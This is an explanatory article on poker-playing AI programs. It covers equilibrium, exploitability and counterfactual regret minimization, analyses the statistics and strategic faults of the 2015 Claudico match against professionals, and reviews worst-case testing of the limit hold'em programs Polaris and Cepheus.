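# What matches between game-solving programs and human professionals show about AI under hidden information

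## Hidden information, equilibrium and the two ways to measure a strategy

Computer poker is a field of artificial intelligence research in which programs play poker against each other and against people. Since 2015, its best-known events have been long, staged matches with human professionals. A program named Claudico lost the first no-limit match in 2015. DeepStack and Libratus, built by separate research groups, beat professionals in the winter of 2016–17, and a later program won at a six-player table. Poker attracted researchers because players hide their cards, and many situations outside games also involve hidden information. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) cites the defence of strategic resources and medical treatment recommendations as areas where related methods had already shown promise.

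These programs all approximate a Nash equilibrium, a game theory concept that is more about not losing than about winning a lot. That difference affects what a victory over professionals is evidence of. Games small enough to solve by hand can show the difference.

### Hidden information and the need to randomise

In an imperfect-information game, some player does not know the full state of play, such as the opponent's cards. In chess both players see the whole board, but *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives two ways to turn it into an imperfect-information game. One is to shade some squares so that neither player can see enemy pieces on them, and the other is to make both players move at the same time. Simultaneous moves count because they are equivalent to one player moving first and hiding the move.

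A poker player who takes over a half-finished hand needs to know how it has been played, whereas a chess player who takes over a game needs only to see the board. The right poker decision depends on the opponent's range, meaning the probability distribution over the hidden cards the opponent may hold, given the play so far. A large bet suggests strong cards only if the opponent would seldom make it with weak ones. Whether the opponent would bet large with weak cards depends on the reply they expect, which depends on what they think the player holds. Moravčík and colleagues quote John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, who described this reasoning as asking "what is the other man going to think I mean to do". Because the reasoning is circular, nobody can analyse a poker situation in isolation from the rest of the game.

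A strategy, in the technical sense, is a rule set in advance that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. Perfect-information games always have an optimal strategy that never randomises, but games with hidden moves can require randomising. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who knows it, and the same goes for any other fixed choice. A player who picks each of the three with probability 1/3 breaks even on average, even against an opponent who knows the probabilities. Poker players can also be exploited if they are predictable. If a player bets only with strong cards, an opponent who knows this folds to every bet, and if the player bluffs with every weak hand, the opponent calls.

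### The game and its units

Heads-up no-limit hold'em is two-player Texas hold'em in which a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. Before the deal, the dealer must put the small blind into the pot and the other player must put in the big blind, which is twice as large. In the format researchers use, the big blind is 100 chips and each player starts every hand with 20,000, or 200 big blinds. Each player receives two private cards. Four rounds of betting follow, the first before any shared cards appear (the pre-flop), the second after three shared cards (the flop), and the others after a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). On their turn, a player can fold, which gives up the pot; call, which matches the opponent's bet; or raise. If there is no bet to match, a player can check, which adds no chips to the pot. If nobody folds, both players show their cards, and the player with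 the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the five shared cards wins the pot. The players then swap the dealer's seat and start again with full stacks, so every hand is a fresh sample of the same game.

Results are in thousandths of a big blind won per hand, or mbb/hand. Poker players usually count big blinds per 100 hands, and 1 big blind per 100 hands equals 10 mbb/hand. According to Moravčík and colleagues, professionals regard 50 mbb/hand as a sizable edge. A player who folds every hand loses fifteen times that, an average of 750 mbb/hand, because folding loses 1,000 mbb when posting the big blind and 500 when posting the small one. A player who loses thousands of mbb/hand would therefore lose much less by folding every hand.

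### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Heads-up poker is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player wins exactly what the other loses. If u(s, t) is the average amount per hand that strategy s wins from strategy t, then a best response to s is a strategy t that wins the most against s, and so makes u(s, t) as small as possible. This smallest value is the worst case of s.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. With two players, this means each strategy is a best response to the other. In two-player zero-sum games, this kind of stability is equivalent to safety. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that the highest payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold them. This payoff, v, is the value of the game. It follows, as Schmid proves, that a pair of strategies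 is an equilibrium exactly when each has the best possible worst case.

The exploitability of a strategy s is how much more it loses to its best response than an equilibrium strategy would. It equals v, the value of the game, minus the worst-case payoff of s. Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for any other, and an opponent who knew enough about the strategy could win that amount.

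One seat may be better than the other, so v need not be zero. But an equilibrium strategy secures at least v in one seat and at least −v in the other, and the two add up to zero. A player who follows such a strategy and plays both seats equally often therefore has no expected loss, whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent knows the strategy in full. The whole approach to computer poker rests on this guarantee.

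The equilibrium guarantee applies to the expected result, so an equilibrium player can still lose a session to bad cards. It doesn't hold in games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum. It also guarantees only a minimum expected result, even against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round. The largest expected win against a weak opponent comes from a best response to that opponent, but a best response is usually exploitable itself, just as always playing paper loses to scissors.

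### A bluffing game worked by hand

Rock-paper-scissors is a little too symmetrical to model poker well, because its uniform strategy earns the same against every opponent. A small betting game is a better model. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) calls it the clairvoyance game and credits the solution to Ankenman and Chen, but *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (1971) had already analysed the same situation.

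The pot holds 1 chip. One player, the bettor, has a winning hand or a losing hand with probability 1/2 each, and knows which. The other player, the caller, does not. The bettor either checks, in which case the player with the better hand wins the pot, or bets 1 chip. Facing a bet, the caller either folds and gives up the pot or calls by putting in 1 chip, and then the player with the better hand wins everything. Similar situations come up in real poker games. *The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, describes a five-card stud player who shows a 5, 6, 7 and 8 against a visible pair of kings, and who wins only if the hidden fifth card is a 4 or a 9.

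The bettor should bet every winner, since a check earns the pot and a bet earns at least that. If the caller calls half the time, a bluff with a loser wins the pot of 1 half the time and loses the bet of 1 half the time. That averages 0, the same as checking, so the bettor gains nothing by bluffing more or less. If the bettor bluffs with half the losers, two of every three bets are winners and one is a bluff. A caller who calls all three loses 1 chip twice and wins 2 chips once (the pot and the bettor's chip), which totals 0, the same as folding. The caller cannot gain by changing strategy either, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. Ferguson and Ferguson call this reasoning the indifference principle. By this principle, a player facing an optimal opponent who mixes between several actions should play so as to make the opponent indifferent between them.

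Counting the pot as money to be won, the bettor's average earnings per hand are as follows.

| Bettor, who always bets winners | Caller always folds | Caller always calls | Caller calls half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Bluffs half the losers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bluffs every loser | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The middle row illustrates the zero-sum guarantee. The equilibrium bettor earns 0.75 chips per hand whatever the caller does. Against a caller who always calls, for instance, the winners bring in 2 chips half the time and the bluffs lose 1 chip a quarter of the time. The row also shows that the equilibrium bettor doesn't take advantage of the caller's mistakes. Never folding is a bad mistake, and a bettor who stopped bluffing would earn a full chip per hand from it, while the equilibrium bettor still earns 0.75.

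The last column matters most for reading match results. A bettor who bluffs with every losing hand gives up a quarter of a chip per hand against a caller who always calls, and that quarter is the strategy's exploitability. Against the equilibrium caller, the same bettor gives up nothing and averages 0.75, as a perfect bettor would. A match against that caller therefore cannot reveal the flaw, even over a million hands with all the luck taken out of the score.

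An equilibrium strategy can profit from some mistakes. A bettor who timidly checks every hand earns only 0.5 chips against the equilibrium caller, a quarter of a chip less than the game is worth, because a bettor playing the equilibrium never checks a winning hand. Bluffing too often is a different kind of error, since equilibrium play does include bluffing, but at a lower frequency. Hold'em offers many chances to make the first kind of error, which is how a program that doesn't study its opponents can still win money from people. Its winnings measure only the errors that lose money against its own strategy.

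Equilibrium strategies can also differ in how much they win from an opponent's mistakes. If the bettor can choose the size of the bet and bets x into the pot of 1, the equilibrium caller calls with probability 1/(1 + x), and the bettor makes x/(1 + x) bluffs for every bet with a winning hand. The bettor's earnings rise with x, so the right bet is all the chips. Suppose the bettor has 2 but bets only 1. Ganzfried shows that the caller can then call with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and still be in equilibrium. At exactly 1/2, bluffing with 1 instead of 2 costs the bettor nothing. Strictly between 1/2 and 2/3, betting the wrong size costs the bettor money with winning and losing hands alike. Even this tiny game therefore has infinitely many equilibria, and knowing that a program plays one of them is not enough to determine what it will win from a given person's mistakes.

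### How a program approaches equilibrium

The clairvoyance game takes only a few lines of algebra to solve. For larger games, the standard tool is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a self-play algorithm whose average strategy approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. It is built on a rule called regret matching, which *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains using rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round.

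A player chooses rock, the opponent chooses paper, and the player loses a dollar. The regret for an action is what it would have earned against the opponent's actual move, minus what the player's choice earned. Rock has regret 0. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret so far, which gives 0 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors. If the player then plays scissors and the opponent plays rock, the new regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 1, 2 and 0. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Actions with negative totals get probability zero, and if no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly.

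This rule works poorly against a live opponent, since anyone who knows it can do the same calculations and anticipate the player's choices. CFR uses it for practice instead. The program plays a huge number of rounds against itself before it plays any opponent.

Poker adds the difficulty that a hand is a sequence of decisions made in partial ignorance. CFR deals with this by keeping separate regret totals for every situation as the acting player sees it, that is, for every combination of own cards, shared cards and betting so far. One pass of the algorithm goes like this:

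1. In every such situation, turn the current regret totals into action probabilities by regret matching.
2. For each action there, compute what the player would earn on average by taking it and then following the current strategies to the end of the hand.
3. Weight the result by the probability that chance and the opponent's play lead to this situation, as if the player had been steering towards it on purpose. This "as if" is what the word counterfactual refers to.
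4. Subtract the equally weighted earnings of the current mix of actions, and add the difference to the action's running total.
5. Add the current probabilities to a running average, in which a situation counts for more when the player's own strategy is more likely to reach it.

The clairvoyance game shows this behaviour. Both players start at 50–50 for every decision. After one pass, the bettor always bets winning hands, and the caller, who has faced as many bluffs as real hands, always calls. After the second, the bettor has stopped bluffing, since every bluff now loses. After the third, the caller, who has been calling only against winning hands, calls just a quarter of the time. The players keep adjusting to each other in this way, and the strategy from any one pass is a bad one to play. Their average strategies converge to bluffing with half the losing hands and calling half the bets.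 Neller and Lanctot say the most common misunderstanding of CFR is that the final strategy converges to equilibrium, when only the average strategy is guaranteed to.

Schmid explains why it works. A player's total regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets in the separate situations, so keeping each of those small keeps the total small. If the two players' average regrets add up to ε, neither can gain more than ε by deviating from the average strategies. With regret matching, the bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of passes, so halving the bound takes four times as much computing.

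The theorem applies only to the game the algorithm solves. Moravčík and colleagues count more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points in no-limit hold'em, roughly comparable to go and too many for any computer to go through. Programs have to solve a smaller substitute, or only the part of the game they have reached, and the theorem does not establish how exploitable the resulting strategy is in real hold'em.

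### What a match measures

A match estimates a win rate, the average amount won per hand from the opponents actually played. Because this depends on both strategies, it can mislead anyone who wants to know how good one of them is. Moravčík and colleagues give the example of an exact equilibrium strategy for rock-paper-scissors against a strategy that plays rock almost every time. The two tie, though the equilibrium strategy is unbeatable and the other is close to the worst possible. They report the same thing in no-limit hold'em, where two programs that broke even against each other differed widely in how much an opponent built to exploit them could win. Win rates may not even rank players consistently, since, as Schmid notes, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

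Exploitability is also an incomplete measure, because it describes the worst possible opponent but not how hard that opponent is to find. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose to their best response, so they have the same exploitability, even though the first is clearly better at chess. Win rate may be more useful for choosing a sparring partner, but it is the wrong measure when an adversary has both the time and a reason to study the program.

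No-limit hold'em is too large for researchers to compute an exact best response, so they can only bound a program's exploitability from below by finding an opponent who beats it. If people beat a fixed program by 100 mbb/hand over enough hands to rule out luck, its exploitability is at least 100 mbb/hand, because a best response would do at least as well as they did. If the program wins by that margin instead, the match measures its win rate against those people, but its exploitability could still be anything from zero upwards.

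## Claudico, 2015: a human win reported as a statistical tie

In the spring of 2015, four professionals beat Claudico at heads-up no-limit hold'em by about 92 mbb/hand. A human win sets a lower bound on a program's exploitability if the program stays fixed and the match is long enough to rule out luck. But the developers changed Claudico during the match, and the score fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, so the university that ran the event announced a tie. The individual hands are more informative than the score because in them the professionals found specific faults in how the program worked.

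### The match

Noam Brown, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm built Claudico at Carnegie Mellon University. Sandholm organised the match, which ran from 24 April to 8 May at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. The professionals were Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, all among the top heads-up specialists. Each played 20,000 hands, for a total of 80,000. They played two daily sessions of 750 to 800 hands each, according to *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"* (Walters and Watts, 2015).

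The organisers used duplicate dealing to reduce the role of luck. Each professional had a partner who played the same hands with the cards reversed, so Les held the cards Claudico had held against Polk, and Li held those it had held against Kim. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Ganzfried (2015) gives the example of a player who wins 5,000 chips with a pair of aces against the computer's kings, which looks like good play. But the partner, holding the kings against the computer's aces, loses 10,000. Over the two hands, the people have lost 5,000 chips with the same cards as the computer, so the computer played better. Partners sat in separate rooms so they couldn't compare cards. When the Los Angeles Times visited for *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015), Polk and Kim were playing in front of empty spectator stands, and Les and Li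 were in a windowless back office.

The chips had no cash value. The casino and Microsoft put up $100,000 in prizes, of which each player received at least $10,000. The top three split the remaining $60,000 in proportion to how far each one's profit exceeded the last-place player's. Ganzfried notes that this gave each player a reason to try their best. As a group, though, the professionals would have earned the same $100,000 if Claudico had beaten them all.

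They finished 732,713 chips ahead. The prizes below come from the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Man bests machine in two-week poker tourney at Rivers Casino*.

| Player | Partner | Chips won | mbb/hand | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Kim | 529,033 | 265 | $44,676 |
| Polk | Les | 213,671 | 107 | $26,734 |
| Kim | Li | 70,491 | 35 | $18,589 |
| Les | Polk | −80,482 | −40 | $10,000 |

Duplicate dealing corrects for the luck of the deal only in a pair's combined score, so luck still affects individual scores and therefore the prizes. Polk was 400,368 chips ahead after the first week but had lost almost half of that lead by the end. In *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*, Crowe (2015) attributes this to a change in Claudico's strategy. But Crowe also reports that Les was 228,066 chips behind after the first week, and Les then won back nearly as much as Polk lost. Their combined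 lead fell only from 172,302 chips to 133,189. Since they were playing the same deals from opposite sides, most of the swing in their individual scores probably came from the cards.

### Why a statistical tie isn't a tie

*Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), Carnegie Mellon's announcement, reported that the humans' lead was slightly too small to be statistically significant and that the match had therefore "ended in a statistical tie". It quoted Sandholm calling even a tie "a tremendous achievement". Ganzfried, who helped build the program, called the same score "a relatively decisive win for the humans", significant at the 90% level but not the 95%.

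Both descriptions are consistent with the same statistics. If the two sides had been equally good, luck would have given one of them a lead this large between 5% and 10% of the time. That isn't strong enough evidence to conclude with 95% confidence that the humans were better. But concluding that the sides were equal would require a match long enough to rule out any difference that matters, and this one was far too short.

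Estimating how much too short the match was requires the standard error, the typical size of the error that luck introduces into the win rate. Ganzfried doesn't give one, but a range can be reconstructed from the two significance levels, assuming a two-sided test. The organisers did not publish the resulting figures. A lead is significant at 90% if it is at least 1.645 standard errors, and at 95% if it is at least 1.96. The lead of 92 mbb/hand was significant at 90% but not at 95%, so the standard error must lie between 92/1.96 and 92/1.645, or 47 to 56 mbb/hand. Multiplying that by the square root of the number of hands, 80,000, gives the spread (standard deviation) of a single hand.

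| | If the lead just missed 95% | If the lead just reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, mbb/hand | 47 | 56 |
| Spread per hand, big blinds | 13 | 16 |
| 95% interval for the human edge, mbb/hand | 0 to 183 | −18 to 201 |
| Hands needed to detect an edge of 50 mbb/hand | 550,000 | 780,000 |

The third row shows that the score does not justify calling the result a tie. The score is as consistent with a true human edge of 183 mbb/hand, more than three times what professionals regard as sizable, as it is with no edge.

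The last row shows how many hands it would take to have an 80% chance of detecting a real edge of 50 mbb/hand at 95% significance. The formula is ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/50)², where σ is the spread per hand in mbb and 0.84 is the allowance for 80% power. To play that many hands at the 2015 pace, the four professionals would have needed three to four months of daily play. With 80,000 hands, the chance of detecting such an edge was less than one in five, so the most likely announcement was a statistical tie even if one side was better by 50 mbb/hand. Walters and Watts had nevertheless written at the halfway point that the competition's design ensured a scientifically significant outcome.

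Duplicate dealing did help. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *AIVAT*, found a spread of about 26 big blinds per hand in uncorrected games between programs. If the raw spread in Pittsburgh was similar, duplicate dealing removed 40% to 50% of it, and without it the human lead would have been only one standard error. (AIVAT, the correction method that gives the paper its title, removes much more, and the DeepStack team used it a year later.)

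Sandholm's second argument for a draw was that 732,713 chips is less than half a percent of the $170 million that the players and the program had bet in total. This percentage is a poor measure of skill because it would be small even for a professional with a sizable edge. An edge of 50 mbb/hand over 80,000 hands comes to 400,000 chips, or about a quarter of a percent of the same total.

Polk objected that the developers would have been less cautious if they had been ahead. "I don't think they'd have the same attitude," he told the Los Angeles Times. Poker players usually accept much weaker evidence. Ganzfried mentions two challenge matches of 15,000 hands each, in which Polk beat Ben Sulsky by 247 mbb/hand and Kim beat Nick Frame by 139. With a standard deviation of 26 big blinds per hand, the standard error over 15,000 hands is about 212 mbb/hand, so both accepted victories were statistically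 weaker than the win over Claudico.

Later accounts differ on how decisive the loss was. Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* repeated the claim of a draw, and Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*, presented the program as the first to play no-limit hold'em "at a competitive level" with the best humans. Moravčík and colleagues, from the University of Alberta group behind DeepStack, call the margin "huge" and cite the loss as evidence that programs of Claudico's type were behind expert play. They do not mention that the result was not statistically significant, though Schmid, a member of the same group, later placed it "on the very edge of the statistical test". The professionals were probably better than Claudico, but the match is weak evidence of how much better.

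### How Claudico chose its moves

Claudico was an improved version of Tartanian7, the program that won the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Like other strong programs of the time, it relied on abstraction, which means solving a smaller game that groups similar hands and bet sizes together. This reduces the roughly 10¹⁶⁰ situations in the real game to about 10¹⁴.

The developers chose the bet sizes by hand, from a tenth of the pot in some situations up to all the player's chips, and used an algorithm to group the cards. *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing* (Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) describes the method as used for Tartanian7. Before the flop, the program kept all starting hands distinct. There are 1,755 different flops once equivalent suits are merged, and the algorithm sorted them into 60 groups, putting two flops together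 if an earlier abstraction had often treated hands on them alike. It then grouped the players' private hands separately within each group of flops, so that each of 60 units of a supercomputer could work on its own part of the game without waiting for data from the others.

Claudico's developers ran CFR on the abstract game for several months, using 961 processor cores. They then rounded small action probabilities down to zero, most aggressively in the later betting rounds, where CFR had collected fewer samples. The finished strategy filled about two terabytes, which according to Spice and Watts was far more than the team could analyse. It included moves that poker manuals advise against, such as limping, which means just matching the big blind as the first player to act. Claudico, whose name is Latin for "I limp", limped with close to 10% of its hands, and the professionals' own analysis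 suggested that this made money.

People can bet any whole number of chips, so many of their bets were missing from the abstraction. Claudico dealt with these by action translation, which means treating such a bet as a nearby one that the abstraction does contain. Let x be the opponent's bet as a fraction of the pot, and let A and B be the nearest smaller and larger sizes in the abstraction. Claudico treated the bet as A with probability

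f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and as B otherwise. In Ganzfried's example, the opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500, and the nearest options are a check and a bet of a quarter of the pot. Then x = 0.2, A = 0 and B = 0.25, which gives f(x) = 0.05/0.3 = 1/6. One time in six, the program responds as if the opponent had checked.

The formula comes from the solutions of simplified poker games, and the clairvoyance game shows why it is a sensible choice. The equilibrium caller in that game calls a bet of x with probability 1/(1 + x), which is 5/6 for a bet of 0.2. A caller who uses translation instead treats the bet as size zero one time in six and always calls, since 1/(1 + 0) = 1. The other five times, the caller treats the bet as 0.25 and calls with probability 4/5. The average calling probability is 1/6 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 5/6, the same as in equilibrium, and the two match for any A, B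 and x.

On the river, Claudico stopped using its stored strategy and calculated a new one. This was endgame solving, an early form of subgame solving. The program first worked out both players' ranges, assuming both had followed the stored strategy up to that point. It then solved the rest of the hand with a finer grouping of cards and with bet sizes chosen for the actual pot. Polk told Ganzfried that the river play was the strongest part of the program.

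However, the method has no general guarantee. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses in secret and the second player then replies. Suppose a solver choosing the second player's move assumes that the first player picks each option with probability 1/3. Every reply then breaks even, so the solver may settle on always playing rock, which loses every round to a first player who switches to paper. Because the opponent can depart from the strategy the solver assumes, Schmid classes Claudico's river method as "unsafe".

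### Losing track of the pot

Translation can produce the right calling frequency and still leave the program with the wrong pot size. Ganzfried and Sandholm give an example in which the pot is 5,000 chips, each player has 17,500 left, and the abstraction allows bets of 5,000 and 17,500. The opponent bets 10,000. Claudico's formula gives the program a 0.4 probability of treating this as a bet of 5,000. If it does and then calls, it continues with a strategy for a pot of 15,000 and 12,500 left per player, when the real pot is 25,000 and each player has only 7,500 left. Bluffing is much less attractive in the real situation, because an opponent who has to call 7,500 to win 32,500 should rarely fold. Researchers call this the off-tree problem, because the opponent's bet has taken play outside the tree of situations the program solved.

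Claudico lost one hand because of translation. It held an ace and a four of the same suit and had put in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips before the flop, then folded to a further raise. Calling would have been profitable if Claudico won more than about 25% of the time, and against the opponent's actual pair of nines it would have won about 33% of the time. Translation had scaled down an earlier raise, so Claudico looked up the strategy for a hand in which it had put in about 7,000.

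In another hand, Claudico held a king and a ten, which gave it top pair and a chance at a flush. It had already put in about three-quarters of its chips when the opponent bet everything on the turn. Calling would have taken roughly 5,000 more chips, with 35,000 to win, so Claudico needed to win only about one time in eight, but it folded. The opponent held an ace and a two, which was behind at that point. The mistake began on the flop, when the opponent made a raise slightly below the smallest size in the abstraction. The formula had about a 3% chance of treating that raise as a call, and it did so here. From then on, Claudico used a stored strategy meant for a far smaller pot.

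Ganzfried and Polk went through the logs of both hands together after the match. They agreed that each fold would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size the program assumed, but was a major mistake in the real pot. A better formula or more bet sizes would make such errors smaller, but an abstraction that a computer can solve will always have gaps. Some of the Alberta programs tried to return to a situation covered by their abstraction by making a bet that restored the expected pot size, even though they would otherwise have avoided that bet. Endgame solving corrected the pot size directly, but Claudico used it only on the river, and both hands ended earlier. Its successor extended the idea to earlier betting rounds, using what Brown and Sandholm, in *Libratus*, call nested subgame solving.

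### Bluffing with the wrong cards

Claudico's river play also had a fault. In one hand, with three spades on the board, it bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700 with a very weak hand and no spade. Neither the size of the bet nor the decision to bluff was necessarily wrong, though Polk found such bets baffling. In the clairvoyance game, the right bet is all the chips, and equilibrium play includes bluffs of the same size.

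The problem was which hands Claudico chose to bluff with. Suppose the board is the jack, ten and four of spades, the king of clubs and the queen of hearts. The three and two of clubs is almost worthless here, and so is the three of spades with the two of clubs. But a player holding the three of spades knows that the opponent cannot have a flush that includes it, such as the ace and three of spades. Poker players call this card removal. It matters most for huge bets, because the opponent will call them with only a few very strong hands. If the clairvoyance game is a guide, the opponent should call a bet of 19,000 into 1,700 about one time in twelve, so removing even a few of the calling hands makes a bluff noticeably more profitable.

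Claudico's endgame solver largely failed to account for this. To keep the calculation small, it grouped hands by their chance of winning against the opponent's range. The two weak hands are equivalent by that measure, so the solver could not bluff with one and give up with the other. During the match, the developers noticed the problem and removed the large bets from the program's options.

Kim later told Ganzfried that, according to the professionals' analysis, Claudico had been making a profit with those bets. The bluffs could have been exploitable and still made money from players who had little practice against bets of ten times the pot. Ganzfried suspects that even the best humans use such bets too rarely. The profit may also have been luck, since a few pots of that size can outweigh thousands of ordinary hands. Removing the bets protected Claudico from an opponent who had learned to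 exploit them, but it may have lowered its win rate against the four people it was playing.

### Opponents who study the program

Tartanian7 had beaten every opponent in the 2014 competition with statistical significance. Ganzfried points out that those opponents were mostly fixed approximations of equilibrium too. Such a program may make an awkward bet by accident, but it doesn't learn to repeat bets that work. Before Pittsburgh, the developers had tested their programs only against other programs, and Ganzfried writes that they had no idea what to expect from top players.

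The professionals had seen Tartanian7 play before the match. During the match, they played up to twelve hours a day and on some days spent another two to four hours on analysis, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Polk kept notes on unexpected moves. Claudico didn't track its opponents' play. A 3% chance of misreading a raise matters little if the raise comes up by chance, but an opponent who has found the error can make that raise whenever the pot is large. Ganzfried thought that such errors could together become a serious liability against people trying to exploit them, and understood from Polk that this was Claudico's biggest weakness.

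The professionals won more slowly later in the match, so the chip counts don't show them gaining from what they learned. They were 626,892 chips ahead after 42,100 hands (Crowe, 2015, *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI*), a rate of 149 mbb/hand, but won only 28 mbb/hand over the remaining 37,900. Claudico was changing too, since the supercomputer kept refining its strategy throughout the match and the developers had removed the large bets. But the drop is only 1.1 to 1.3 standard errors, so luck alone could explain it. The evidence that studying the program helped comes from the faults, which the developers could trace to particular steps in the program and had not learned about from the 2014 competition. In 2016, other researchers automated the search for weaknesses with local best response (LBR), a simple program built to attack poker strategies.

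## Worst-case tests of poker programs: limit hold'em and the no-limit audit of 2016

Researchers needed an attacking program for no-limit hold'em because the game is too large to calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly. Limit hold'em is much smaller, with about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, because its rules fix the size of every bet and cap the number of raises. The program Polaris played professionals at limit hold'em in 2007 and 2008, and by 2011 its developers could compute exactly how much it could have lost to a perfect opponent.

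### Polaris against professionals

In July 2007, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami each played about 2,000 hands in Vancouver against Polaris, a program from the University of Alberta. The event used the same reversed-card arrangement as the later Pittsburgh match. It consisted of four matches, and a side needed a margin of 25 big blinds to win one. The humans won two, lost one and drew one. They finished $395 ahead with a $10 big blind, or about 10 mbb/hand. *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports no statistically significant difference in skill, and the Alberta team noted that one or two hands could account for the whole sum.

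In the 2008 rematch, held partly online and partly in Las Vegas, Polaris played seven players from the coaching site Stoxpoker. It won three of the six matches, lost two and drew one, becoming the first program to beat professionals in a meaningful poker contest. *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008) describes a match in which Mark Newhouse won 251.5 big blinds from Polaris. IJay Palansky, playing the same cards Polaris held against Newhouse, lost 307.5, so Polaris won the match. Over all six matches, Polaris was ahead by about 33 mbb/hand, roughly one standard error, so luck could easily explain this result too.

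Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, reanalysed the logs of both events. Because the developers knew Polaris's full strategy, Johanson could replace each hand's result with an average over all the cards that Polaris might have played the same way. Together with a second correction for luck, this cut the standard error by almost two-thirds. On the adjusted figures, Polaris was about 50 mbb/hand ahead in 2007, when it had officially lost, and about 60 ahead in the five 2008 matches that Johanson could analyse. Both leads are around four standard errors. Johanson helped build Polaris, but the method favours neither side on average, so the program probably was better than these opponents.

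### The exact worst case in limit hold'em

Calculating a best response is easier than finding an equilibrium because the program's strategy is fixed, which avoids circular reasoning about what each side expects of the other. The calculation works backwards from the end of the hand, picking the action that earns the most on average against the program's known probabilities. It needs only one pass through the game, but at three billion states per second that pass would have taken ten years. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut this to about a day on 72 processors.

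The researchers reduced the work without approximating, mainly by organising the calculation around what both players can see, namely the betting and the shared cards. At any such point the attacker may hold any of up to 1,326 pairs of cards. The program's strategy can't depend on which pair it is, so the calculation has to look up that strategy only once. The researchers also merged situations that differ only by equivalent suits, and split the rest into 24,570 pieces for separate processors.

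The 2008 version of Polaris switched between five strategies. A best response would have won between 227 and 264 mbb/hand against each, four to five times what professionals regard as a sizable edge. Johanson later called the program "shockingly exploitable by human standards", though it had been competitive with some of the best humans at this form of poker.

Matches between programs were also a poor guide to exploitability. Rockhopper won the elimination event for limit programs at the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition but was exploitable for 300 mbb/hand. Hyperborean, the Alberta entry, lost to it by 3 mbb/hand but was exploitable for only 135, the least of the seven programs Johanson and colleagues tested. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by 9 and was exploitable for 399. Its designers accepted a bad worst case in exchange for larger wins against weak opponents, and it won the event scored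 by total winnings.

The calculation also revealed a problem with abstraction. The longer CFR ran on an abstract game, the closer its strategy came to equilibrium in that game, but the strategy's exploitability in real limit hold'em fell quickly at first and then rose slowly. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

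### Cepheus and a lifetime of poker

In January 2015, the Alberta group announced Cepheus, a limit program that used no abstraction. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes running a variant of CFR called CFR+ on the whole game for 68.5 days, using 4,800 processor cores. CFR+ never lets an action's regret total fall below zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time comes back into use as soon as it starts doing well. The researchers measured exploitability directly and kept the final strategy instead of the usual average because it was less exploitable, at 0.986 mbb/hand.

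"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" calls the game "essentially solved" based on a thought experiment in which someone plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, always making the best response to Cepheus. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 milli-big-blinds (mbb), so the standard error over the lifetime total of about 61 million hands is 5,000/√61,000,000, or 0.64 mbb/hand. To have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, the player needs an expected edge of 1.64 standard errors, or about 1.05 mbb/hand. Cepheus loses slightly less than that on average, so even a perfect opponent would have more than a one in twenty chance of finishing behind.

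Bowling and colleagues also played Cepheus against older programs, for two million hands against each. The losses below have 95% margins of error of about 3 mbb/hand. The exploitability given for Polaris 2008 is that of its equilibrium component.

| Program | Exploitability, mbb/hand | Loss to Cepheus, mbb/hand |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
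| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

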